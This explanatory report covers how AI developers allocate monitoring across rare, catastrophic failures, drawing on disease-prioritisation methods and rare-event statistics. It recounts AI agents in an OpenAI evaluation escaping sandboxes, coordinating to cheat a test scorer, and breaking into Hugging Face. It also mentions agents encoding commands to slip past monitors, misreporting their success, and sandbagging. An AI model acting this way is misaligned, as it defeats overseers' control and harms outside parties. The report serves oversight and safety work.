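# Allocating monitoring across rare but catastrophic AI failures

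## Why AI developers cannot watch for every failure equally

AI developers use automated monitors to check what their models do and, where possible, the reasoning the models write down. People then investigate the cases that seem serious. There is far more activity than either the monitors or people can examine closely, and the failures that would do the most harm are the rarest, so every developer has to decide where to focus its monitoring.

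A decision of this kind played a part in an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and using other tools.) OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. Sandboxes, which are sealed-off virtual computers, should have kept the agents away from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents communicated through an improvised message board, reached the internet on July 8, and took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13.

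METR, a group that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI afterwards. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted clues to how the test's automated scorer worked, because many of them had tasks with no solution and were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that came up on the board belonged to a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

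OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was going on. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the later response did not know what the board was or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported a second sign. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the agents and decided that the test could go on. In early July the agents' traffic knocked out a server. OpenAI took it offline, closed the holes it had found and resumed the tests on July 7. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered a security incident. Agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network set off the company's next alarm on July 19, six days after the break-in. Its staff connected the alarm to the break-in the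 next day.

None of these alerts came from OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour (conduct that departs from what the developer intends), because those monitors were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had assigned them to the work it judged riskiest, which was the models in use inside the company and the training runs of its most advanced models. This ranking failed because the isolation around the tests failed. It had seemed sensible, since a test in an isolated environment looks safer than a model with access to the company's network.

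OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system, as expanded by late August, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. An earlier page might not have been enough. In June, the staff on call had an alert, knew which test had caused it, and let the test continue.

### What is scarce

Monitoring uses computing power. After the incident, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. In August 2026, OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute (the computing power used to run the models), though the share varies by workload. OpenAI does not intend to charge its customers for it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The system already limits this overhead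 by running detectors that need little compute on everything and using more demanding ones only on what the first detectors flag.

Money had largely relieved this shortage by November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports monitoring across most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal settings where models use tools.

Human attention is harder to get, as METR's inquiry illustrates. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, each recording a single agent's run. There was too much to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. The investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 a transcript. It covered only about one week of activity, by agents the investigators already knew were worth examining.

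False alarms take up the same attention. According to a summary of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) by Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, false alarms keep the company from running round-the-clock paging on all its workloads. Only alerts from the training of its most advanced models can page staff at any hour. Other alerts page staff only during working hours, and paging is off for internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent.

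How much time developers have before harm is done also matters. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, once the agents could run code on one Hugging Face server, they gained administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something concerning. For the gravest alerts, the people on call should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This process is meant to take at most an hour, well within the 13 hours, but an alert on Saturday, July 11 that waited until Monday morning would have come too late.

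Even with testing before release, developers must still choose which failures to monitor most closely. Exhaustive testing would require putting a model in every environment it might operate in, which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts is impossible. Some failures will therefore first appear in use, where only monitoring can catch them.

### Terms for describing a monitor

A session, the unit that developers monitor, is one run of an AI system on a task or conversation. A monitor is an automated system that reads sessions and raises alarms. Review capacity is the number of sessions that people can examine in a given time.

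To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a monitor reads 1,000 sessions, 10 of which contain a real failure. It flags 9 of those 10, along with 99 of the 990 harmless sessions.

- A *failure mode* is a distinct way in which an AI system, or a safeguard on it, can go wrong and cause harm. Example: a coding agent reports that it ran the tests when it did not.
- The *base rate* is the share of all sessions in which a given failure occurs. Here it is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.
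- *Recall* is the share of real failures that the monitor flags. Here it is 9 in 10, or 90%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags. Here it is 99 in 990, or 10%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged sessions that are real failures. Here it is 9 in 108, or about 8%.

Precision depends on how common the failure is, as well as on the monitor's recall and false-positive rate. It determines how much of the reviewers' time is wasted. In this case, 11 of every 12 alarms are false, even though the monitor catches nearly every failure.

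A *catastrophic failure* causes harm that is very large and hard to reverse, such as mass deaths or the loss of critical systems. The Hugging Face break-in was far less harmful, though OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* ranks it as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models.

### The same choice in public health

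Health agencies have faced this problem for much longer than AI developers. Public-health surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of data about disease so that officials can act in time. Doctors report cases, laboratories test samples, and epidemiologists look for patterns. Animal-health agencies do the same for herds and flocks. These agencies cannot test every person or every cow, and they must use the same laboratories and field staff to monitor many diseases. Seasonal influenza fills hospital beds every winter, while a new strain that could start a pandemic may appear once in a few decades. If a laboratory uses all its capacity on seasonal influenza, it has none left to look for the new strain.

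The agencies have had to work out in some detail which diseases to list, whom to test, and how much a long run of negative results should reassure them. An AI developer has to answer much the same questions. Epidemiologists also use some of the same measures under other names, calling recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value".

### An invented developer with four failure modes

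The developer in the table below and all its figures are invented. The developer runs 1,000,000 sessions a week, and its staff can review 500 of them, or one in 2,000. Losses are in arbitrary units, where one unit is the harm from a single piece of misreported work. The last column gives the expected loss, which is how often a failure happens in a given period multiplied by the harm each time.

| Failure mode (invented figures) | Base rate | Average number a week | Loss each time | Expected weekly loss |
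|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misreporting finished work | 1 in 200 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| B: destroying a user's data | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| C: breaking into an outside system | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| D: real help towards a mass-casualty weapon | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001 | 100 million | 10,000 |

Modes A, B and C have real counterparts. OpenAI describes evaluations that check, among other things, whether a model misleads users about what stopped it from completing a task, takes destructive actions, or attacks infrastructure outside its task. Mode D involves a person who wants to do harm and a safeguard that should have blocked the request.

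At these rates, A happens about every two minutes, B seven times a day, C once in ten weeks, and D once in about 190 years. A is 50 million times as frequent as D, yet D's expected loss is only twice as large.

Simple rules for allocating the 500 reviews work badly here. If the developer allocates them by how often each failure happens, A gets 495, and the modes responsible for four fifths of the expected loss get almost none. If it allocates them by the harm each failure causes, D gets all 500 after rounding, and the modes responsible for three fifths of the expected loss get none. Picking sessions at random favours no mode, but it would find only two or three cases of A a week and one case of B in about 40 weeks. Finding the first case of C would take nearly 400 years, and the first case of D nearly 400,000.

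The failures have equal expected losses but differ in other ways. A causes 5,000 units of loss every week, so the developer can plan for it. In almost every week, and over almost every reviewer's career, D causes no loss, but when it happens it causes 100 million units at once. Using a single unit for both is also a value judgement, since it treats one case of D as being as bad as 100 million misreported tasks. Someone who thinks that no number of misreported tasks is as bad as a massacre will reject that equivalence, and the disagreement can't be resolved by calculation.

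The table also counts each failure as one session. The Hugging Face break-in, a case of mode C, involved runs by about 700 agents within a few days. If real failures cluster like that, a rate of one in ten million is an average over long periods with few failures and a few weeks with many.

The base rate of D is the least certain number. If it were one in a billion, the expected loss would be 100,000 units a week, more than six times that of A, B and C together. At one in 100 billion, the loss would be 1,000 units, the smallest in the table. The developer's own records would probably show no cases of D for years at either rate.

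## Deciding which failures go on the watch list

The invented developer starts with four named failure modes, but a real developer has to choose its own from a very large number of things that could go wrong. Any failure it leaves off the list gets no monitor of its own. Health agencies make similar lists by scoring threats on several criteria and combining the scores, a method called multi-criteria decision analysis. This method requires experts to state what they care about, and it works well enough for familiar diseases. For very rare and very harmful threats, combining scores in the usual way can give badly wrong results, and health agencies keep a separate kind of list for some of them.

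### How a health agency ranks threats

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's agency for infectious disease, built a spreadsheet tool for ranking threats. In its handbook, ECDC (2017) recommends seven steps. The agency doing the ranking first writes down what it wants to rank, why, for which territory and over what period. It chooses the diseases, then the criteria, and divides each criterion into levels. Experts then weight the criteria. To reduce bias, they ideally do this before the ranking starts or are a separate group from the scorers. A panel scores every disease, the spreadsheet ranks them, and the agency checks how much the ranking depends on its assumptions.

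ECDC tried this in February 2017 on 30 diseases, from salmonellosis to Ebola, that could spread across European borders. Its 29 experts received a factsheet on each disease, discussed the diseases in groups of three or four, and then scored them individually on six criteria, each with four levels. The weights in the table come from two different panels and add up to 1.

| Criterion | Lowest level | Highest level | Weight, first panel | Weight, second panel |
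|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the disease enters the territory within five years | under 1% | over 99% | 0.082 | 0.115 |
| Peak yearly cases per 100,000 people | under 1 | over 1,000 | 0.127 | 0.173 |
| Share of cases that are fatal | under 0.1% | over 10% | 0.391 | 0.321 |
| Chance that the threat grows within five years | under 1% | over 99% | 0.070 | 0.105 |
| Years lived with disability per 100 cases | under 1 | over 100 | 0.095 | 0.163 |
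| Cost to society per 100 cases | under €1 million | over €100 million | 0.235 | 0.123 |

The first panel ranked 36 made-up diseases in groups of four, and statisticians estimated the weights that best explained the 45 usable sets of answers. The second panel compared made-up diseases two at a time and voted on which was the greater threat. ECDC used the second panel's weights in its ranking. It attributes the difference between the two sets of weights mainly to the different experts. That is a little uncomfortable, because the weight on economic cost fell by almost half from the first panel to the second.

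Each level stands for roughly ten times the one below. On four of the criteria, the tool gives the levels the values 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. (The two criteria that are probabilities start at 0.005.) It then converts each value *x* into a score:

score = 1 − log(*x*) / log(*x*ref)

Here *x*ref is a reference value. The handbook defines it as the value of the highest level, but the formula would then divide by the logarithm of 1, which is 0. The formula works if *x*ref is the value of the lowest level, and the four levels then score 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The tool multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds up the results.

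The weights strongly affect how the tool treats rare diseases. With the first panel's weights, one step up in fatality adds 0.130 to a disease's total, while going from the lowest level of yearly cases to the highest adds 0.127. With the second panel's weights, one step up in fatality adds a little less than two steps up in cases. Both panels were therefore willing to rank a rare, deadly disease above a common, mild one, but the first gave fatality much more weight relative to cases.

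ECDC advises users to rerun the ranking with equal weights to see which ranks change. It also warns that the ranks are purely relative and have no numerical value, so a disease with twice the score of another doesn't need twice the laboratory time. ECDC describes the tool as a supplement to other methods. In 2026 it listed the spreadsheet as unavailable, but national and regional agencies have continued to adapt the method.

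### Two rankings

In October 2022 the French health ministry asked the country's High Council for Public Health for a list of priority diseases. Ploin, Alexandre and colleagues published the result in December 2024 in *Prioritisation of infectious diseases from a public health perspective*. Of the 95 entries, 94 were known diseases or groups of diseases. The other was "Disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people.

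Seventy-seven of the council's experts each divided 100 points among ten criteria. On average, they gave fatality 16.1 points, potential to emerge and spread 12.8, impact on the healthcare system 12.2 and impact on the patient 10.4. They gave 9.7 to impact on society and 8.7 each to yearly incidence and impact on socially vulnerable groups. The rest went to unmet needs for treatment (8.4), prevention (7.5) and surveillance (5.5). Ninety-eight physicians then rated the diseases on the eight criteria that call for judgement, giving 50 ratings for each disease, and four epidemiologists supplied the figures for incidence and fatality.

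Viral haemorrhagic fevers, a group that includes Ebola and Marburg, scored highest among the known diseases, with 62.9 out of 100. Disease X has no known fatality rate, so the team tried all four fatality levels. Its scores ranged from 59.4 to 75.4, and it ranked first or second each time. Fifteen entries scored above 40 and went into a high-priority group, though the team admits that the cut-off has no statistical basis. The French surveillance and alert system already covered 43 of the 46 known entries in the two upper groups, so the exercise mostly confirmed what France was already watching.

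Some of the rankings are odd for anyone worried about catastrophes. Rhinoviruses, parainfluenza and seasonal coronaviruses, which mostly cause colds, scored 56.0 as a group, above both influenza viruses that could jump from animals to people (55.2) and the emerging coronaviruses behind SARS, MERS and COVID-19 (49.3). An entry for scabies, lice and bed bugs came 31st, ahead of smallpox and mpox, which came 34th. Polio came 49th, in the group that the study labels "non-priority".

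There are decent reasons for some of this. Several criteria measure what France still lacks, and France already has a polio vaccine. Smallpox shares its entry with mpox, a much milder disease, so one score has to cover both. An AI developer could make the same mistake by listing "unsafe chemistry answers" as one failure, with mode D hidden among thousands of trivial cases. But the arithmetic also matters, because the French team added up weighted values from the tool's uneven scale (0.005, 0.05, 0.5 and 1) without taking logarithms first. This favors diseases that reach the top two levels on many criteria over diseases that are extreme on only one or two.

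The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) ran a similar exercise for 14 countries. *Prioritisation and risk ranking of epidemic-prone diseases for emergency preparedness and response* (Kamara, Guyassa and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day workshop in Comoros in May 2023. The organisers started with 28 diseases that had caused outbreaks in the region between 2019 and 2022, and the participants cut the list to 22. Twenty-eight experts scored each disease from 1 to 4 on 19 equally weighted criteria. The team then multiplied the average score for epidemic potential by the average score for severity.

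Ebola had the highest risk score, 12.7 out of 16, followed by Marburg (11.8), cholera (11.1) and COVID-19 (9.9). The experts scored preparedness separately, and it was lowest for an "unknown disease", at 1.6 out of 4. Separate scoring was a good decision because a serious threat may already be well covered. For example, measles and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever had similar risk scores, 8.6 and 8.2, but their preparedness scores were 3.0 and 2.0.

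Kamara and colleagues acknowledge that recent outbreaks of Ebola and COVID-19 may have swayed the experts. An AI developer ranking its failures in the months after the Hugging Face break-in could be swayed in the same way. Starting from recent outbreaks also risks missing rare threats. A developer that built its list from four years of its own incident records would almost certainly leave out mode D, which happens about once in 190 years.

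### Where the arithmetic fails

Suppose the invented developer asks a panel to score its failure modes from 0 to 100 for frequency and for severity, with equal weights. Mode A, misreporting finished work, is the most frequent and does little harm, so the panel gives it 100 for frequency and 5 for severity, an average of 52.5. Mode D, giving real help towards a mass-casualty weapon, gets 0 and 100, an average of 50. A outranks D, although D's expected loss is twice A's.

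The panel's scale compresses the differences in harm. One case of D does 100 million times as much harm as one case of A, but its harm score is only 20 times as high. Scoring strictly in proportion to the real figures wouldn't help much. A and D would both average almost exactly 50, while B would average about 0.5 and C less than 0.03, even though A, B and C all have the same expected loss. Expected loss is frequency multiplied by harm, and adding the two instead favors any failure that is extreme on one of them.

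Logarithms fix this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms. In base 10, adding 1 to the logarithm multiplies the original number by ten.

| Failure mode | Log of average number a week | Log of loss each time | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: misreporting finished work | 3.7 | 0 | 3.7 |
| B: destroying a user's data | 1.7 | 2 | 3.7 |
| C: breaking into an outside system | −1 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
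| D: real help towards a mass-casualty weapon | −4 | 8 | 4.0 |

D is now first, and its lead of 0.3 corresponds to a factor of two in expected loss. Equal weights give the same ranking as expected loss. Putting more weight on severity gives catastrophes more priority than expected loss alone would justify. That is a legitimate choice, but the developer should make it deliberately.

ECDC's tool takes logarithms, so it avoids the worst of the problem, but its four levels would still be too few here. Harms from 1 to 100 million units need nine levels if each level is ten times the last. If everything above 100 units counted as "high", a break-in and a mass-casualty attack would get the same severity score.

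The East African method multiplies frequency and severity levels that each run from 1 to 4. Suppose failure A gets 4 for frequency and 1 for severity, B gets 3 and 2, C gets 2 and 3, and D gets 1 and 4. B and C then score 6, while A and D score 4, and the failure with the largest expected loss ties for last. If each level stands for a large multiple of the one below, the levels already behave like logarithms, and the developer should add them instead.

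A sensitivity test would have partly caught the original mistake. If the developer changed the weights from 50:50 to 48:52 in favour of severity, D would lead A by 52 to 50.6. A ranking that reverses when the weights shift by two percentage points is suspect, but the test can't show which order is right.

Even the corrected ranking depends on D's uncertain base rate. If the rate were ten times lower, D would score 3.0 and come last. Estimation methods can narrow the range, but a developer that relies on the ranking alone could drop its worst failure from the watch list because of a guess about the base rate.

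### A list with its own entry rule

The alternative is to take the worst failures out of the ranking and list them separately based on the harm they could do, however rare they seem. Global health has had such a list for years in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, the agreement under which countries report outbreaks to WHO.

Under the annex, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS. It does not have to estimate how likely another case is, and more common diseases cannot lower the priority of these four.

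For everything else, including outbreaks of unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that countries will restrict travel or trade?

A country that answers yes to any two of these questions must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. Countries always apply the questions to some diseases, such as cholera, yellow fever and Ebola.

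Smallpox and polio are on the single-case list in Annex 2 but came 34th and 49th in the French ranking. The French ranking is for deciding where to put surveillance, research and prevention over the next few years, while Annex 2 sets out what to report as soon as it appears. A disease can therefore deserve a small share of the routine budget and still call for an immediate response to one case.

The invented developer could combine the two approaches. A rule such as "any failure that could kill more than 50 people in one incident" would put D on the separate list, where it would stay even if its base rate were estimated wrongly. A and B would stay in the ranking. C is harder to place because the harm depends on which outside systems the agents break into. The developer may need to split C in two, separating systems like a hospital network from those like a website for sharing models.

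The four questions would also suit AI incidents that fit no entry on the list. The agent that one of OpenAI's teams saw on the internet in late May was behaving unexpectedly, and its activity had spread beyond where it was supposed to stay. Under a two-out-of-four rule, those two answers would have been enough to escalate the incident, without anyone having to show that the harm was already serious.

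A separate list also has drawbacks. It doesn't determine how much attention each entry should get, and it is useful only while it is short. Every team can imagine how the failure mode it works on could kill people, so the entry rule has to be strict enough to exclude most of these failure modes.

### The lists that AI developers use

AI companies and lawmakers have mostly gone for separate lists. The best known is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category", with regular testing and planned safeguards, if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

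- *Plausible:* OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable:* tests can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe:* a plausible scenario reaches the threshold for severe harm.
- *Net new:* nobody could have caused the harm in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable:* people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right.

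The three categories that qualify are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards, usually before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development.

The framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave a model its first Critical rating for cybersecurity and still referred to the 2025 framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, uses the same three categories. The company's ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2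 Astra and Sol*, are Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two, so OpenAI now has a publicly available model above a danger threshold in every category on its list.

The law sets a lower threshold. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In the EU, developers can follow a code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

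SB 53, as California passed it in 2025, counts serious injuries as well as deaths. It counts harm only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

An attack that did $20 billion of damage would therefore count as a catastrophe in California but fall below the threshold in OpenAI's own framework. The company says the difference is deliberate. The legal document describes how OpenAI meets the rules, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

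The EU code and OpenAI's legal document list the same four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means distorting people's behaviour, for instance through influence operations or election interference. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Neither is a Tracked Category, although the self-improvement category overlaps with loss of control.

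### Threats that are hard to measure

A threat must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to be included in the Tracked Categories. One that fails the measurability test stays out, however severe it might be, whereas in a weighted ranking its severity could make up for that failure.

OpenAI has a second list for such cases. Its "Research Categories" are capabilities that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, or that do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. There are five:

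- acting over long periods without human direction;
- sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in safety tests;
- replicating and surviving independently;
- undermining safeguards;
- helping with nuclear or radiological weapons.

OpenAI commits to studying these, improving the tests and sharing findings where it can. It also suggests responses, such as requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model rates High or Critical in any Tracked Category.

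The Hugging Face break-in involved behavior from both lists. The agents used hacking skills, which OpenAI tracks and measures, but their escape from isolation and their choice of target belong with the Research Categories. Testing whether a model can break into a server is much easier than finding out beforehand whether it will do so unprompted, halfway through a task with no solution.

Requiring thresholds to be measurable makes sense for deciding whether to release a model. The Preparedness Framework attaches heavy obligations to its thresholds, up to halting development. If nobody could measure whether a model had crossed a threshold, those obligations would depend on who argued most persuasively.

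Requiring a test that predicts the failure makes less sense as a rule for what to monitor, because a monitor needs the failure to leave a trace that someone could recognise in a session. An agent that disables a logging tool leaves clear evidence, even if no test predicted it. A model that sandbags may leave none, even if a test predicted it, because a deliberate failure can look just like an honest one. Copying OpenAI's categories onto a watch list would also fill it with capabilities, when a monitor has to look for events. For example, "Cybersecurity" covers both a criminal using a model to attack a bank and a model attacking one on its own initiative, and a monitor would need to look for different signs of each.

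A threat such as manipulation can lose its place on the watch list if it doesn't fit the criteria. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion, but the company removed it in the 2025 revision, saying that it didn't meet the criteria for inclusion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists what the company relies on instead: its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing. He accepted that much of the answer has to come from society, but he didn't think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He noted that the old Critical threshold had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that ran against their own interests.

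The EU code put manipulation back on the watch list, but OpenAI still calls its approach "exploratory" and has no settled risk tiers for it. The company thinks monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before it. If so, OpenAI depends most on its monitors for the catastrophe it is least able to measure in advance. Manipulation is also hard to monitor, since each conversation in an influence campaign may look harmless by itself.

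The other criteria also leave things out. "Instantaneous or irremediable" excludes harm that builds up slowly and can still be repaired, and SB 53 counts only the harm from a single incident. Neither list would ever include mode A, although the invented developer loses 260,000 units a year to it, as much as to five cases of C. That is fine as long as the developer also keeps a ranking for common failures, because otherwise nobody is responsible for A.

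OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. A watch list could use the same rule for failures that would clearly be severe but whose likelihood is uncertain. But the rule only works for threats that someone has already thought of. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* included a workstream for "unknown unknowns", much as the French team scored Disease X. An entry called "unknown" gives a monitor nothing specific to look for, so a developer can find those failures only by also inspecting some sessions that no list would have picked out.

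## Estimating how often a failure happens when it has seldom or never been seen

The invented developer's ranking depended on D's base rate, which its own records can't supply. The developer can count common failures directly, but it has to infer the rates of rarer ones from a clean record, near misses, lesser incidents or expert opinion. Each of these inferences relies on an assumption that gets harder to check as the failure gets rarer.

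### What a clean record rules out

Counting works well for common failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained severe evasion of a monitor, and in about 2% the agent severely misrepresented its success. With roughly 170 cases of each, chance alone would shift each estimate by only about 0.3 percentage points either way.

The invented developer reviews 500 random cases a week, or 26,000 a year. A year of reviews should find about 130 cases of mode A (misreporting finished work), which is enough to estimate A's rate. The expected number for mode B (destroying a user's data) is 1.3, with a 27% chance of finding none. If the reviewers found exactly one case, the 95% confidence interval for B's rate would run from about 1 to 214 cases a week.

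Suppose a year's reviews find no cases of some failure. If the failure occurs in a share *p* of sessions, and sessions are independent, the chance that *n* sessions are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

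With 26,000 clean sessions, the bound is 3/26,000, or about one in 8,700. At a million sessions a week, the data are compatible with up to about 115 cases a week. That limit is useful for B, whose true rate is 50 a week, but it is more than a million times the assumed rate for D (real help towards a mass-casualty weapon). To bring the bound down to D's assumed rate of one in 10 billion, the developer would need 30 billion clean sessions, or about 577 years of its entire traffic, and would have to examine every session perfectly.

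Real examinations miss some failures. If a monitor catches only a share *r* of them, the bound rises to 3/(*r* × *n*), so a monitor with 10% recall needs ten times as many clean sessions for the same bound. Clustering also weakens the bound, because a thousand sessions from one test, all with the same tools and the same tempting shortcut, provide much less evidence than a thousand unrelated ones.

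In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It had found agents encoding commands to get past monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet, but no sabotage, scheming or sandbagging. If a monitor with perfect recall had read 10 million such sessions, finding no cases of a given failure would put its rate below 3 in 10 million. At 10% recall, the limit would be 3 in a million. Recall is hard to measure for a type of failure with no known real cases. OpenAI's monitor had caught everything that employees reported independently, but employees mostly report what is easy to notice.

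The clean record also applied only to coding traffic, and not to evaluations like those behind the Hugging Face break-in four months later.

OpenAI researchers give a more careful bound in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They audited about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations after the release of GPT-5.4 and found no new type of misbehaviour. The rule of three would put the rate of any new type below one in 233,000. Their own limit was 0.00286%, or one in 35,000, because they assumed that the audit would reliably detect a type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten undetected types. A type has to appear about 20 times on average for ten appearances to be likely enough, and 20 in 700,000 is one in 35,000. Even this limit depends on the audit never missing a type with ten cases.

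Someone who needs a single estimate rather than an upper limit can add half a case to the count, as Williams and colleagues do when they compare rates. For zero cases in 26,000 sessions, this gives about 19 cases a week. With no observed cases, the estimate depends only on the amount of data, so it would be the same for B, C and D.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

All these counts describe a model that is already in use. To estimate rates before release, Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, remove everything after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts the misbehaviour. They call this method deployment simulation and have tested it on 20 categories of misbehaviour across several GPT-5 releases.

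The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Simulation is most useful when rates change. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, it did no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

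The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. When they removed that source of error, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

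The environment is harder to reproduce for agents, because they run commands and read files that may no longer exist. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses, and gave it the old code and records of earlier tool calls. When a GPT-5.4 judge tried to tell real runs from simulated ones, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

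That makes the simulation realistic but not large enough. Mode C (breaking into an outside system) happens once in 10 million conversations, so a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. The researchers use a catastrophe with this same rate as an example of one they would probably miss.

Old conversations may also leave out the conditions that cause a new failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long-running tasks, that showed new kinds of failure during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed these failures, and the company paused access to the model. Even a long record without failures is weak evidence about how a model will behave over days if the record comes from models that work for minutes.

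### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting failures ignores that some harmless answers came much closer to being harmful than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information. A model's answers to the same query vary between attempts, so each query has an "elicitation probability", the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refused on one attempt might produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts.

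Their method forecasts how dangerous the worst query in a large deployment will be, using a much smaller test:

1. Take *m* test queries and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each, by sampling many answers or by calculating the chance of one particular harmful answer from the model's word probabilities.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
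3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share *S* of all queries that would score above each. A standard estimate for the *i*th highest is *i*/(*m* + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, through the ten points.
5. For a deployment of *n* queries, set *S* to 1/*n*. The forecast score is then ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back to a probability through *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

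The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three distributions. One of these, the Gumbel, has an upper tail that shrinks exponentially, so the logarithm of *S* falls in a straight line as the score rises. A model's scores are not guaranteed to follow the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues motivate it by analogy with how smoothly models improve with training, and then check whether it fits.

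Suppose that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend holds, it will fall by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then elicit the failure about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have found nothing.

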